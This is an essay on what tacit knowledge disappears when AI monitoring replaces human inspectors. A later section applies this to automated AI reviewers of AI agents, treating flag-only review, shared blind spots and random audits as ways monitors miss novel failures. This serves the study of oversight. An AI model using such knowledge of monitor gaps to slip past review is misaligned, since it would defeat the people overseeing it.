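# What tacit knowledge is lost when AI monitoring replaces human inspectors

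## What inspectors know and what is replacing them

An inspector is a person who checks sites, structures or items against rules first-hand. Examples include food safety officers, building inspectors, workers who walk around gas wells looking for leaks, and content moderators who read posts for social media companies. Governments and companies are now giving parts of this work to sensor-driven AI monitoring, which automatically collects measurements, images or text and uses software to determine what counts as a problem. Software can apply written rules, but inspectors also rely on much knowledge that nobody has written down. Whether losing that knowledge matters depends first on what it is.

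### One visit to a kitchen

Bingham and Lavau (2012), in *The object of regulation*, followed a British food safety officer, whom they call Alison, on an uneventful, unannounced visit to a Malaysian restaurant. It was the restaurant's first inspection, and Alison brought a checklist, one section of which covers the business's own system for finding and controlling the points where food can become unsafe. She then wrote a report and gave the manager ten priority actions. She also warned him that missing paperwork would affect his hygiene rating, which diners can look up and which the council uses to decide how soon to inspect again.

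Alison reached past a stack of boxes in a corner behind the freezer, found a mouse dropping and squeezed it between her fingernails. It was hard, so probably old. A couple more lay on the kitchen floor below some missing ceiling tiles. She said mice get in at places like that, then took her torch to the shelves in the cooking area, which she thought would be nice and warm for them. She could have closed the restaurant if there had been droppings on food surfaces, but she found none there and told the manager to call his pest contractor. The manager brought out sheets of fridge temperatures, and the researchers remark that the numbers varied slightly and appeared to be real. Identical figures might have suggested that somebody had made them up. Alison explained why a wooden chopping board harbours bacteria, but left it where it was. Her ten actions were fewer than the offences she had seen.

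The council's file would contain the rating and the ten actions, but probably not the squeezed dropping or the reason for searching the warm shelves. Bingham and Lavau plainly admire Alison, but while the visit is good evidence of what she relied on, it is not evidence that she was right. Nobody tested her inferences. No laboratory dated the dropping, and there may have been a family of mice above the ceiling.

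### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses in acting or judging but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known statement of the idea, from 1966, is that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that a person can say they know how to ride a bicycle without being able to tell how they keep their balance.

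Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. A person who recognises a face or judges a kitchen attends to the whole and relies on many particulars, which are known only "subsidiarily", through what they contribute to the whole. He holds that no one can rely on a particular in this way and focus on it at the same time, and that staring at it alone destroys its meaning. So we can tell what we attend to but are unsure or quite ignorant of what we rely on. If he is right, an agency that interviews its inspectors will get an incomplete list of what they rely on, and the inspectors will not be able to say what is missing.

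Little of what Alison did was tacit in this strict sense. No checklist included her reason for looking in warm places, but she could explain it to the researchers who were with her, and anyone could add it to a checklist. It is harder to write down how an experienced inspector judges a kitchen to be "not really bad, but it's not good," as Alison did. A machine would have to learn this from examples, and whether it can is disputed. The definition above covers both knowledge that hasn't been written down and knowledge that can't be put into words, though the two call for different remedies.

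Discretion, as distinct from tacit knowledge, is an inspector's freedom to decide where to look, what counts as a violation and what to do about it. An agency can abolish discretion by issuing a stricter manual, without automating anything, and its inspectors will then have knowledge they are not allowed to use.

### Six things an inspector may supply

Beyond the checklist, an inspector may contribute any of the following.

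1. Perceiving cues that no instrument records. The hardness of the dropping is one, and the feel of a surface under a fingertip another. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives such cues legal force. Under its 2024 rule for oil and gas sites, according to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, operators everywhere except Alaska's North Slope must inspect by ear, eye and nose, and any sign of leaking gas that they notice this way counts as an emission they have to repair.

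2. Knowing what is normal for this site. A hum or a smell is informative only to someone who knows how the place usually hums and smells. Alison had little of this knowledge, since the restaurant was new to her, and had to fall back on how restaurant kitchens generally look.

3. Combining weak signs. One old dropping proves very little. Alison put it together with the gap in the ceiling, a pest report three months old and the absence of droppings near food, and judged that the restaurant could stay open.

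4. Choosing where to look. Nobody can examine every surface of a large kitchen before lunch, so most of the inspection consists of places the inspector skips.

5. Interpreting a rule for a case. Bartram (2018), in *Picking Battles with Buildings*, describes a Chicago inspector, Bill, in a block of three flats with broken windows, a missing front-door lock, water damage and crumbling brickwork. He could have cited the owner for each. He said the building wasn't in such bad shape and cited nothing. "All buildings have code violations", another Chicago inspector told her, and if that is so, enforcing the code always involves selection.

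6. Noticing something on no list. A listed failure is a kind of failure that somebody designed, instructed or trained a monitoring system to detect. A novel failure is on nobody's list when it first occurs. BSE, or mad cow disease, was once a novel failure in food safety, and European law on removing the riskiest tissue from carcasses followed the outbreak of the late 1980s.

The kitchen visit is only a weak example of that last contribution. Alison crouched in the walk-in fridge, shone her torch on a colander of defrosting meat and said she was struggling to see what it was. Bingham and Lavau wonder whether she was showing a capacity for surprise, then concede that this may be claiming too much. It probably is, because she already knew that unlabelled meat was an offence. Noticing something truly new is also the hardest contribution to credit to anyone, because people retell an inspector's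 catches, while misses usually leave no record.

The six also overlap. For example, a person who doesn't know how a compressor normally sounds won't notice a new sound. An inspector who supplies them does not necessarily do good, either. Bartram found that Chicago's inspectors used their discretion to spare low- and moderate-income homeowners and to pursue professional landlords. Her statistics suggest that both habits backfired, raising tenants' rents and lowering the value of the spared homeowners' properties. A machine that cited every violation would lack Bill's judgment, but it is debatable how great a loss that would be.

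### Which steps the machines take over

An inspection has roughly five steps. Somebody chooses a target, senses what is there, classifies it, decides what to do and follows up. The last four match the functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) said a machine can take over, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different extent. Choosing a target comes first because inspectorates can rarely visit everything. Alison, for example, had more businesses to deal with each month than she could inspect, and some got only a letter.

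A risk-scoring model chooses what to inspect. Alison's council already did this in a simple way, by comparing each restaurant's rating with those of all the other food businesses in its area. Newer systems search more data. Russia's labour inspectorate intends to use AI and drones from 2027, beginning with construction. Its head expects the software to report possible violations quickly and reveal hidden patterns in employers' behaviour (Петров, 2026, *Роструд начнет применять ИИ и беспилотники для охраны труда с 2027 года*). The US Food and Drug Administration has begun to use AI on goods offered for import, and before and during some inspections, according to Med Device Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*. A score that draws on past inspections includes the inspectors' judgment, and it will become outdated if the visits stop.

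A fixed sensor does the sensing and some of the classifying. One example is BluBird, Earthview's network of fixed methane sensors, which EPA (2025) considered as an alternative to the standard leak tests. Whoever mounts the sensors chooses where to look only once. The rules for continuous monitoring in EPA's *Guideline Document For Alternative Test Method Requests* (2026) show most clearly how such a device can learn what is normal. The operator first measures the site's methane for 30 days while everything is working as expected, leaving out maintenance. After that, emissions above this baseline count as a leak, and the system must be able to detect an excess of 0.40 kilograms an hour. The operator has five days to complete an investigation if the seven-day average is too high, and 30 days if the 90-day average is too high. The baseline is a narrow kind of knowledge about the site, one number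 for one gas. It also depends on somebody being right that the site was sound during those 30 days, since a leak already running would become part of the baseline.

Computer vision senses and classifies. In June 2026 EPA approved a system from the Spanish firm Sensia that uses machine learning to look for gas in infrared video (Szabo, 2026). The approval covers periodic screening for leaks of 1 kilogram an hour, located to a particular component, which EPA defines as within a metre of the source (half a metre near storage tanks). Operators must respect limits on wind speed and camera distance, and the firm must submit major changes to the algorithm for review before anyone uses them in the field. Approved methods must detect 90% of the leaks above their stated threshold. Inspectors' sense of smell has no comparable figure, and they cannot see methane. Instruments detect cues that people cannot,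 so a comparison limited to what people perceive understates what the instruments can do.

A language model classifies what other people have put into words. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the inspector general of the US veterans' department uses one, Copilot Chat, to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations from its inspections of healthcare facilities. A model used this way can combine weak signs across far more pages than a person would read, but it could take the mouse dropping into account only if Alison had written it down.

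| Machine | Choose a target | Sense | Classify | Decide | Follow up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring model | Yes | No | Ranks sites only | No | No |
| Fixed sensor | Once, when people install it | Yes | Against a threshold | Can trigger an investigation | No |
| Computer vision | No | Yes, through a camera | Yes | No | No |
| Language model | Can suggest | No | Yes, from text | Can draft a finding | Can draft a letter |

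Deciding and following up only partly stay with people, because whoever set the threshold already made a decision for every site at once. When a sensor reading crosses that threshold, the operator must investigate, and nobody in Bill's position can look around and judge that the place isn't in such bad shape.

### Adding, reducing, removing

A regulator can use the same machine to supplement existing inspections, reduce the number of human visits, or take people off the site altogether, and each policy has different losses. EPA allows operators to use approved methane technology "in lieu of, or in addition to" the inspections its rule otherwise requires, including those by ear, eye and nose. By October 2025, EPA's *Oil and Gas Alternative Test Methods* listed sixteen approved methods, fifteen of them for periodic screening, but that count doesn't show how many walks around a site have stopped.

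EPA lets operators make up for a less sensitive leak detector by using it more often. At sites that would otherwise need quarterly surveys with a gas camera or a handheld instrument, operators may screen quarterly with a technology that detects leaks of 1 kilogram an hour. If it detects only leaks of 5 kilograms an hour or more, they must screen monthly, and if it detects only leaks of 15 or more, they must also do camera surveys. The schedule doesn't account for anything else a person on site might have noticed, such as a corroded ladder or a valve wired open.

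When a regulator adds a machine but keeps its inspections, the inspector can still supply all six contributions. Even then the work may change. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and an inspector with a screen may start looking mainly at what the screen highlights. When visits become fewer, much depends on how the agency chooses the remaining ones. Under flag-only review, people see only the cases the machine has marked as suspicious, so even a very perceptive inspector cannot notice a novel failure at a site the machine has passed. A random audit, in which people closely examine cases chosen by chance regardless of the machine's result, keeps some chance of noticing such failures. With nobody on site, the agency has only what the instruments capture and what someone at a desk can make of it.

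Without a machine, there would often be no visit either. Alison's team was already shrinking, with no AI involved, when Bingham and Lavau went out with her. A sensor that replaces her squeezing and peering is different from one at a restaurant that would have received a letter that year instead of a visit.

### When the thing under inspection is an AI system

The same question arises when AI systems check other AI systems. An organisation that runs AI agents can check their behaviour with a human reviewer, who reads the cases passing through the pipeline, or an automated reviewer, an AI model that grades, flags or describes another system's outputs or actions. Staff shortages encourage automation here too. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping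 a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts, and that AI tools would have to do the work "and then report back to us". He wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor its networks and tools continuously. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop. The five steps carry over easily, since a reviewer still has to pick which outputs to read, read them, classify them, decide and follow up. A person who has read thousands of an agent's transcripts may also know what is normal for it and stop at a line that breaks no rule but looks odd. If people read only what an automated reviewer flags, they may never see that line.

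## Which tacit knowledge a machine can learn

If an inspector has never written down how she judges a kitchen, nobody can program a machine to do it from her written instructions. A machine might still learn it another way, depending partly on why she never wrote it down. There is more than one possible reason.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, by the sociologist Harry Collins, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from putting it into words. Collins began working on the subject in the early 1970s with a study of how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and he admits that his earlier writing did not separate the three kinds.

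Relational tacit knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because people keep secrets, or because an expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders knew was relational, and so was Alison's reason for searching the warm shelves. Anyone who thinks to ask can get such knowledge into writing, at least a bit at a time, and then a programmer can turn it into a rule or a language model can read it.

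Somatic tacit knowledge is knowing how to do something with the body without being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can describe it in principle, even if the cyclist can't. He adds that human skills depend on the bodies humans happen to have, and gives cycling on the Moon as an example. An engineer can therefore use any method of balancing that works, rather than copying the cyclist's, though finding one may be a very difficult engineering problem.

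Collective tacit knowledge, like the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and people learn it by living in that society. Collins holds that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from what we know now won't make it explicit, though he adds that some genius may explain it tomorrow. For example, he thinks machines can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how imperfect a loaf may be and still be acceptable. Bill, the Chicago building inspector, was making the same sort of judgment when he cited no violations.

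The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together in one activity, so it makes little sense to classify a whole job as somatic or collective. Collins says the kinds also feel alike to the person who has them, so an inspector probably can't sort her own knowledge into them.

### How experts decide

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, thought rulebooks fall short because experts have stopped using rules. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) describes a learner who changes one mental habit at each stage. A novice follows rules about features that a beginner can recognise, such as the number on a fridge thermometer. Stuart Dreyfus (2004) calls these features "context-free" in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*. At the next stage, competence, the learner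 has met enough similar situations to also recognise features that only make sense in context. With proficiency, she sees the situation as a whole instead of adding up its parts. With expertise, she no longer works out what to do, because seeing the situation brings an action to mind. A master stops monitoring her own performance and is absorbed in the work.

If this is right, an agency that codes the rules its best inspector recites will get a machine that performs like a novice. Hubert Dreyfus had been arguing against AI along these lines since the 1960s, when most AI programs manipulated symbols by logical rules, and it was a good argument against those programs. It is weaker against a machine that learns from cases, because the brothers say that experts rely more on concrete experience than on principles. Hubert Dreyfus later acknowledged that simulated neural networks share some of the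 structure of human skill. The brothers still saw a problem with generalisation, since a network may group a new case with old ones in a way no person would. Their five stages come from descriptions of how people learn, and don't measure how often experts are right.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed commanders of firefighting crews, who have to decide fast, about unusual incidents and examined 156 decision points. They found signs that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of them. In over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as typical of some kind and took the action typical for that kind. Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the researchers had expected commanders to weigh up a pair of options, but most generated only one.

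Klein's team built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, recognising a situation brings to mind which cues matter, which goals are plausible, what should happen next and what people usually do. If events don't match what she expects, the decision-maker looks for more information and reassesses. Otherwise, she imagines carrying out the usual action, then goes ahead if it would work or modifies it if it has a flaw. If she can't easily fix the flaw, she turns to the next most plausible action.

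The expectation is probably the part of this that matters most for inspection. A commander who expects the flames to die back and sees them spread knows that something is wrong before he knows what. Klein regards the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as one sign of real expertise. However, the evidence for the model is what commanders said afterwards, and Kahneman and Klein themselves warn researchers not to expect people to explain their decisions accurately.

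### Learning without being told

Conventional programming means telling a computer exactly what to do, so tasks that people can do but can't explain are hard to automate. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) writes that one way engineers deal with this is to simplify the surroundings until the machine needs no judgment. Robots fit windscreens on assembly lines, for example, but technicians replace broken ones, because that job takes too much adapting on the spot. A regulator could do something similar by requiring every restaurant to store its food in identical cabinets with built-in thermometers.

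Engineers can also use machine learning, which doesn't need a description of the task. Autor's example is recognising a chair. A programmer might require legs, arms, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no back or no legs, and a looser rule would include tables. A learning algorithm instead uses a large set of labelled pictures to infer which attributes make an object more likely to be a chair. It can then recognise chairs that differ somewhat from those in the pictures. Nobody has to know the rule, and Autor notes that programmers can't get it from the trained machine either.

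Computer scientists disagreed in 2014 about how much tacit knowledge machines could learn. Some expected machines to match or exceed people as computing power and data grew. Others suspected that machines would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions. Autor partly supported the sceptics, arguing that people make chairs for sitting on, so a machine that only compared shapes might mistake a traffic cone for a chair. That example is now dated, because ordinary AI models can explain why nobody would want to sit on a traffic cone. The worry about exceptions has held up better, because there are usually few examples of them to learn from.

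Some of the best evidence for learning from examples comes from a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein describe. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, using personality-test profiles of 861 patients. For each clinician he fitted a formula that predicted that clinician's own verdicts from eleven test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people judge inconsistently, whereas a formula weighs the scores the same way every time. So a machine that imitated an inspector might judge more accurately than she does, even if nobody knew what she relied on. But Goldberg's clinicians had only the test profiles to go on, and the formulas had the same scores, whereas an inspector in a kitchen sees, smells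 and touches far more than anyone records.

### What the support agents' machine learned

The best-known modern test comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from American small businesses in online chats. A software firm had used past conversations, labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem, to train an assistant built on the language model GPT-3. The firm gave extra weight to top performers' conversations. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

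The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so colleagues on the same team got it at different times. The researchers could therefore compare each agent's record before and after, while allowing for seasonal changes and experience. With the assistant, agents resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, a 15% rise from 1.97. The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more problems an hour than before and did slightly worse on resolution rate and customer satisfaction. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

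This is what one would expect if the machine had learned the best agents' habits and was passing them on, since those agents would gain little from being shown what they already did. Two further findings support this explanation. When the software broke down, agents who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had been following its suggestions closely. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones, with the similarity between the two groups' messages rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means the same content. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence "only suggestive", because the topics customers raise can also change the wording, and breakdowns were rare enough to make the estimates from them noisy. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in Alibaba's customer service,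 also describes their results as consistent with the spread of good practice, which seems about right.

Chat support suits this kind of learning unusually well. The whole conversation is already text, the company records whether the agent solved the problem, and there were three million chats to learn from. The product was also fairly stable. An inspector's file, by contrast, contains her findings but few of the cues that led to them, and often nobody learns whether a restaurant she passed was really safe. The study also measured people working with a machine, so it can't show how the machine would have done alone. When the machine had too little training data on a topic, it made no suggestion and the agent had to answer without help.

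### When an intuition is worth copying

A machine that learns from an inspector's verdicts will also learn her mistakes. Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition, because Klein had spent much of his career on its successes and Kahneman much of his on its failures, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must have stable relationships between cues a person could observe and what happens later, and the person must have an adequate chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is not one of the conditions, because unskilled intuitions can feel just as convincing as skilled ones.

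They therefore trust a fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse more than a trader's sense that a share will rise. They also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges and grain inspectors but poor performance among court judges and personnel selectors. Auditors appeared on both his lists. They may do well with hard data such as accounts receivable, but much less well with signs of fraud. Other inspectors may be just as uneven, for instance skilled at judging meat but bad at telling whether a manager is lying.

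Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients he had picked out. An inspector could make a milder version of this mistake if she searches hard only where she has a bad feeling. If every building has violations, as one of Bartram's inspectors said, a hard search will nearly always find some and seem to confirm her feeling.

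A machine learns under much the same conditions as an inspector. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building an algorithm include a reliable, measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. Where an inspector has had the chance to become skilled, there is usually a pattern that a machine could learn too. Without such a pattern, her intuition is of little use anyway. A machine can even do better than a person where cues are weak, because it applies them consistently. But an inspector may still have cues the machine never receives, and she may need fewer examples, just as a child can tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of them.

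### A plant that smells wrong

An inspector who has visited a fat-rendering plant for years might stop at the door one day and say that it smells wrong. In this example she is right, and the scrubber, which washes the fumes before they leave the building, is failing.

Part of what the inspector knows may be relational. Perhaps she knows that the plant processes fish on Mondays, so a fishy smell on a Thursday is odd, or perhaps a night-shift worker once told her that the manager switches off the scrubber to save electricity. The obvious way to capture this knowledge is to ask her, rather than to add better sensors or more labelled data. A model might learn the fish schedule from years of dated readings, at far greater expense, but it could not learn of the worker's remark from them.

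Her ability to tell this smell from the usual one is somatic, and recovering it takes both sensors and labels. If no sensor responds to the chemical she is noticing, the cue never enters the data and labels can't help. If a sensor does respond, somebody still has to record which readings came before a failure and which didn't. Some of this knowledge may be easier to describe than it seems. Kahneman and Klein report that nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first say how. By asking them about specific incidents, researchers drew out a range of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became a training programme. A smell may be harder to describe than a baby's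 symptoms, but an agency could at least try such interviews before it buys sensors.

Judging that a smell is "wrong" involves collective knowledge. A rendering plant always stinks, so the inspector is also judging that today's stink is more than the town should have to put up with, which no sensor measures. A machine would learn the past limit from labelled data, such as complaints and rulings, and might apply it more evenly than she does as long as the limit didn't change. Collins would presumably answer that she can also tell when the limit is changing, because she lives among the people who change it, and that neither remedy would recover this ability. However, he was writing before companies trained language models on a large part of what people write. A model given the local news and the council's minutes has some access to the town's opinions without living there. It is unclear whether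 this is the breakthrough Collins left room for or only a very good record of past limits.

### Where the two sides' predictions differ

Both sides can expect a machine to do well on common faults when its data include the relevant cues and outcomes, so high average accuracy can't settle the disagreement. The support agents' results on unusual problems also fit both views. The assistant shortened chats by about 10% on the most routine topics, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest.

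If learning from examples is enough, better sensors and data should keep reducing all of a machine's errors, including those about what is acceptable. If Collins is right, the machine should get steadily better at detecting a failing scrubber, but its errors about what is acceptable should level off.

A change in standards would be a sharper test. Suppose the town stops tolerating a smell it has put up with for decades, and nobody relabels the old cases. Collins's view implies that local inspectors will adjust before the machine does, while the opposing view implies that a model with access to current local writing can keep up.

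Autor's sceptics would expect the machine's misses to cluster among rare and important exceptions, even when its average performance is excellent. The optimists would expect those misses to become fewer as the data grow. The misses are hard to count when the exceptions include failures that nobody has listed.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that if inspectors have had quick, clear feedback, more faults should go undetected after they are removed, until the machine receives the same cues. Removing inspectors who never found out whether they were right should make little difference to how many faults are found, however confident they were.

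## Why monitoring misses failures nobody has listed

A monitoring system can miss a novel failure because the instruments record nothing unusual or because the software puts the case in a familiar category. If people check only what the software flags, nobody learns of the mistake. Better software can prevent only some of these misses.

### Readings that do not change

Monitoring software receives only the instruments' readings. If a novel failure leaves every reading as it would be at a sound site, any software will give the same verdict for both sites. A larger model, or more readings from the same instruments, would not help.

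At the rendering plant, a sensor that responds only to hydrogen sulphide would not detect the scrubber's failure if only compounds that smell of fish were getting through. The inspector would miss some gases too, such as carbon monoxide, which has no smell. Whether removing her creates a new gap depends on whether she could detect anything the sensors can't. The same question comes up when railways ask to replace visual inspections with cars that measure the track.

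### No category for a new case

Even when the readings do change, the software has to assign them to a category. Suppose the plant's classifier has three: normal running, a blocked scrubber and a broken fan. A classifier like this typically computes a score for each category, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total to get probabilities that add up to 1. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give normal running a probability of 94%.

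Now somebody spills a chemical that the plant has never used before, and the scores are −6, −9 and −10. Normal running again gets 94%, because the calculation uses only the differences between the scores. It ignores how low they all are, which might have been a sign that the case resembled nothing in the training data. The 94% means only that "normal" fits the spill less badly than the other two descriptions do.

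An obvious remedy is a fourth category, "none of these". The difficulty is that the designers have no examples to put in it.

### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

Computer scientists call this problem out-of-distribution detection. The training cases all come from known categories, numbered 1 to *K*. In use, an unknown share of cases fits none of these categories. The detector has to sort the familiar cases into their categories and put everything else into category *K* + 1.

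In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm can learn to detect cases unlike its training data. They call the problem learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its class of models could achieve. It must do so for every combination of familiar and novel cases under consideration. The problem is not learnable if every conceivable combination is included.

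Monitoring misses unlisted failures because their sensor readings can overlap with normal ones. If a reading of 5 occurs both on some normal days and during a novel failure, a rule that flags it will raise false alarms, but a rule that doesn't will miss the failure. The best compromise depends on how common the failure is, which data from normal days don't show. In the extreme case, the failure doesn't change the readings at all.

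The problem can remain even when normal and novel cases never give the same reading. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the longer journal version, proves this for models of limited capacity, which include ordinary neural networks. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that removing the limit on capacity isn't enough to solve it. Any finite set of normal cases is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between normal and novel.

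Further assumptions can make detection possible. For example, if every novel case lies more than some known distance from every normal one, the detector can accept anything within that distance of a previously recorded normal case and flag everything else. It will never miss a novel case, and its false alarm rate will fall toward zero as normal cases accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection is possible when normal and novel cases don't overlap and either kind is spread smoothly enough over the possible readings. In both situations, though, nobody can say in advance how many normal cases the detector will need, unless all normal cases fall within a region of known size.

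Garov and Chaudhuri observe that existing detectors still work reasonably well in practice, and suggest that real data and the usual tests may have convenient properties. But nobody can check the distance assumption for a failure that has not happened yet. A fire at the plant would probably give readings far from normal, while someone forging a sheet of fridge temperatures deliberately keeps it close to a real one. Fang and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere and should design different ones for different settings. Doing that requires some idea of what the novel cases will be like.

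The impossibility theorems would also limit an inspector who had only her memory of normal days. But she usually also knows what a scrubber is for and what fumes do to people, so she can judge a strange reading by its likely cause. A language model may know some of this too. The theorems are therefore a strong objection to software that learns only from one site's normal readings, but a weaker one to AI systems in general.

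### Misses that leave no record

Suppose the machine has missed something. Under flag-only review, nobody will find out. The usual measure of success is the share of real failures that the machine caught:

caught ÷ (caught + known misses)

If nobody looks for misses, the number of known misses is zero and the result is 100%, however many there really were.

In 2017 Lakkaraju and colleagues named the general difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example was bail, where researchers can find out whether a defendant fails to return to court only if a judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. If loan officers had approved an application that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. But there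 was no such record for applications that the officers had refused and the system would have approved, because no loan was made. Statisticians can put limits on how well the system would have done, but they can't determine it exactly without further assumptions.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example with invented figures. Doctors scan 500 patients for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and biopsies on 75 of them find 50 cancers. It looks normal in the other 400, and biopsies on only 40 of them find 5 cancers. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans, so the scan caught only about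 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

When a monitoring system is retrained on its own results, the failures it missed never become training examples, so retraining can't correct those misses and may reinforce the system's existing predictions of where trouble occurs. According to *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019), Chicago's food inspection model avoids much of this risk because it sets only the order of visits, and inspectors still go to every establishment.

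### Checking cases at random

A random audit can find failures that monitoring misses, even if nobody knows what kind to expect. It also gives a rough estimate of how common they are. If every case has a 1% chance of being audited, each failure the auditors find represents about 100 in the whole population.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long audited some tax returns at random, though most of its audits target returns that look suspicious. Each year it selects about 15,000 returns at random within groups and examines them almost line by line, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study by university researchers and IRS staff. The agency uses these random audits to find new kinds of noncompliance, estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and train its main risk score. The targeted audits bring in the money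 but aren't used to train that score.

Henderson and colleagues used audit records from 2006 to 2014 to compare ways of choosing tax returns to audit, with the aims of raising revenue and estimating unpaid tax. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield raised plenty of revenue but gave substantially biased estimates of unpaid tax in the population. Adding even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias. But random audits are unpopular because they burden people who have paid what they owe, and the tax agency has been under pressure to cut them.

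Random selection doesn't help if the auditor can't recognise the failure. The IRS adjusts its estimates for what examiners fail to detect. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, this adjustment raised estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014–2016. If the adjustment is roughly right, examiners would miss close to half of the underreporting even when they checked the return carefully. GAO also found that the IRS had not analysed why.

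Small audit samples are another weakness. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the scan's corrected catch rate would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. An agency that finds no novel failure in a few hundred audited cases has learned very little about rare ones.

### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative. A monitoring system handles 1,000,000 cases a week, and 20 of them involve the same novel failure. A person who reads one of those 20 notices the problem 30% of the time. The expected number of notices a week is:

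novel cases × share that somebody reads × chance of noticing

An automated reviewer can read every case, but in this example it detects the problem in at most 5% of the affected ones, and possibly in none.

| Arrangement | Novel cases read per week | Chance of noticing each | Expected notices per week | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 1% of cases | 0.2 | 30% | 0.06 | About 17 weeks |
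| Flag-only review, if the machine flags 0.1% of novel cases | 0.02 | 30% | 0.006 | About 167 weeks |
| Automated reviewer with a different blind spot | 20 | 5% | 1 | About 1 week |
| Automated reviewer with the same blind spot | 20 | 0% | 0 | Never |

The random audit requires reading 10,000 cases a week, which would keep about eight people busy at two minutes a case. With this audit, an average of about 330 affected cases go through before anyone notices the failure, compared with about 3,300 over more than three years under flag-only review. The chance of finding nothing in a whole year is 4% with the random audit and 73% with flag-only review.

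Flag-only review does badly here because of the assumption that the machine flags only one novel case in a thousand. If novel cases tended to look odd and the machine flagged 10% of them, people would notice the problem 0.6 times a week, ten times as often as with the random audit. Flag-only review does better than the audit if the machine flags novel cases at a higher rate than the audit samples them, which nobody can know beforehand.

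Automated review of many cases can catch a problem more often than human review of a few, even when the machine is much less likely to recognise it in any one case. In this example, the automated reviewer would match the random audit if it flagged just 0.3% of the affected cases. False alarms reduce the advantage but don't remove it. Suppose the automated reviewer also wrongly flags one case in a thousand, so that each week it produces one real find and 1,000 false ones. People who read everything it flags and recognise the problem 30% of the time will notice it about once every three weeks, which is still five times as often as with the random audit, with a tenth of the reading.

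All of this depends on what the 5% means. The reviewer may have a 5% chance of catching the failure in each affected case, so 20 cases a week give it 20 separate chances. Or it may always recognise one kind of novel failure in twenty and never recognise the other nineteen, however many cases it reads. The same is true of people, though a team with varied experience is less likely to share a blind spot.

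### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The arithmetic of shared mistakes is simple. If one reviewer misses a share *p* of bad cases and a second misses a share *q*, then the share that both miss is:

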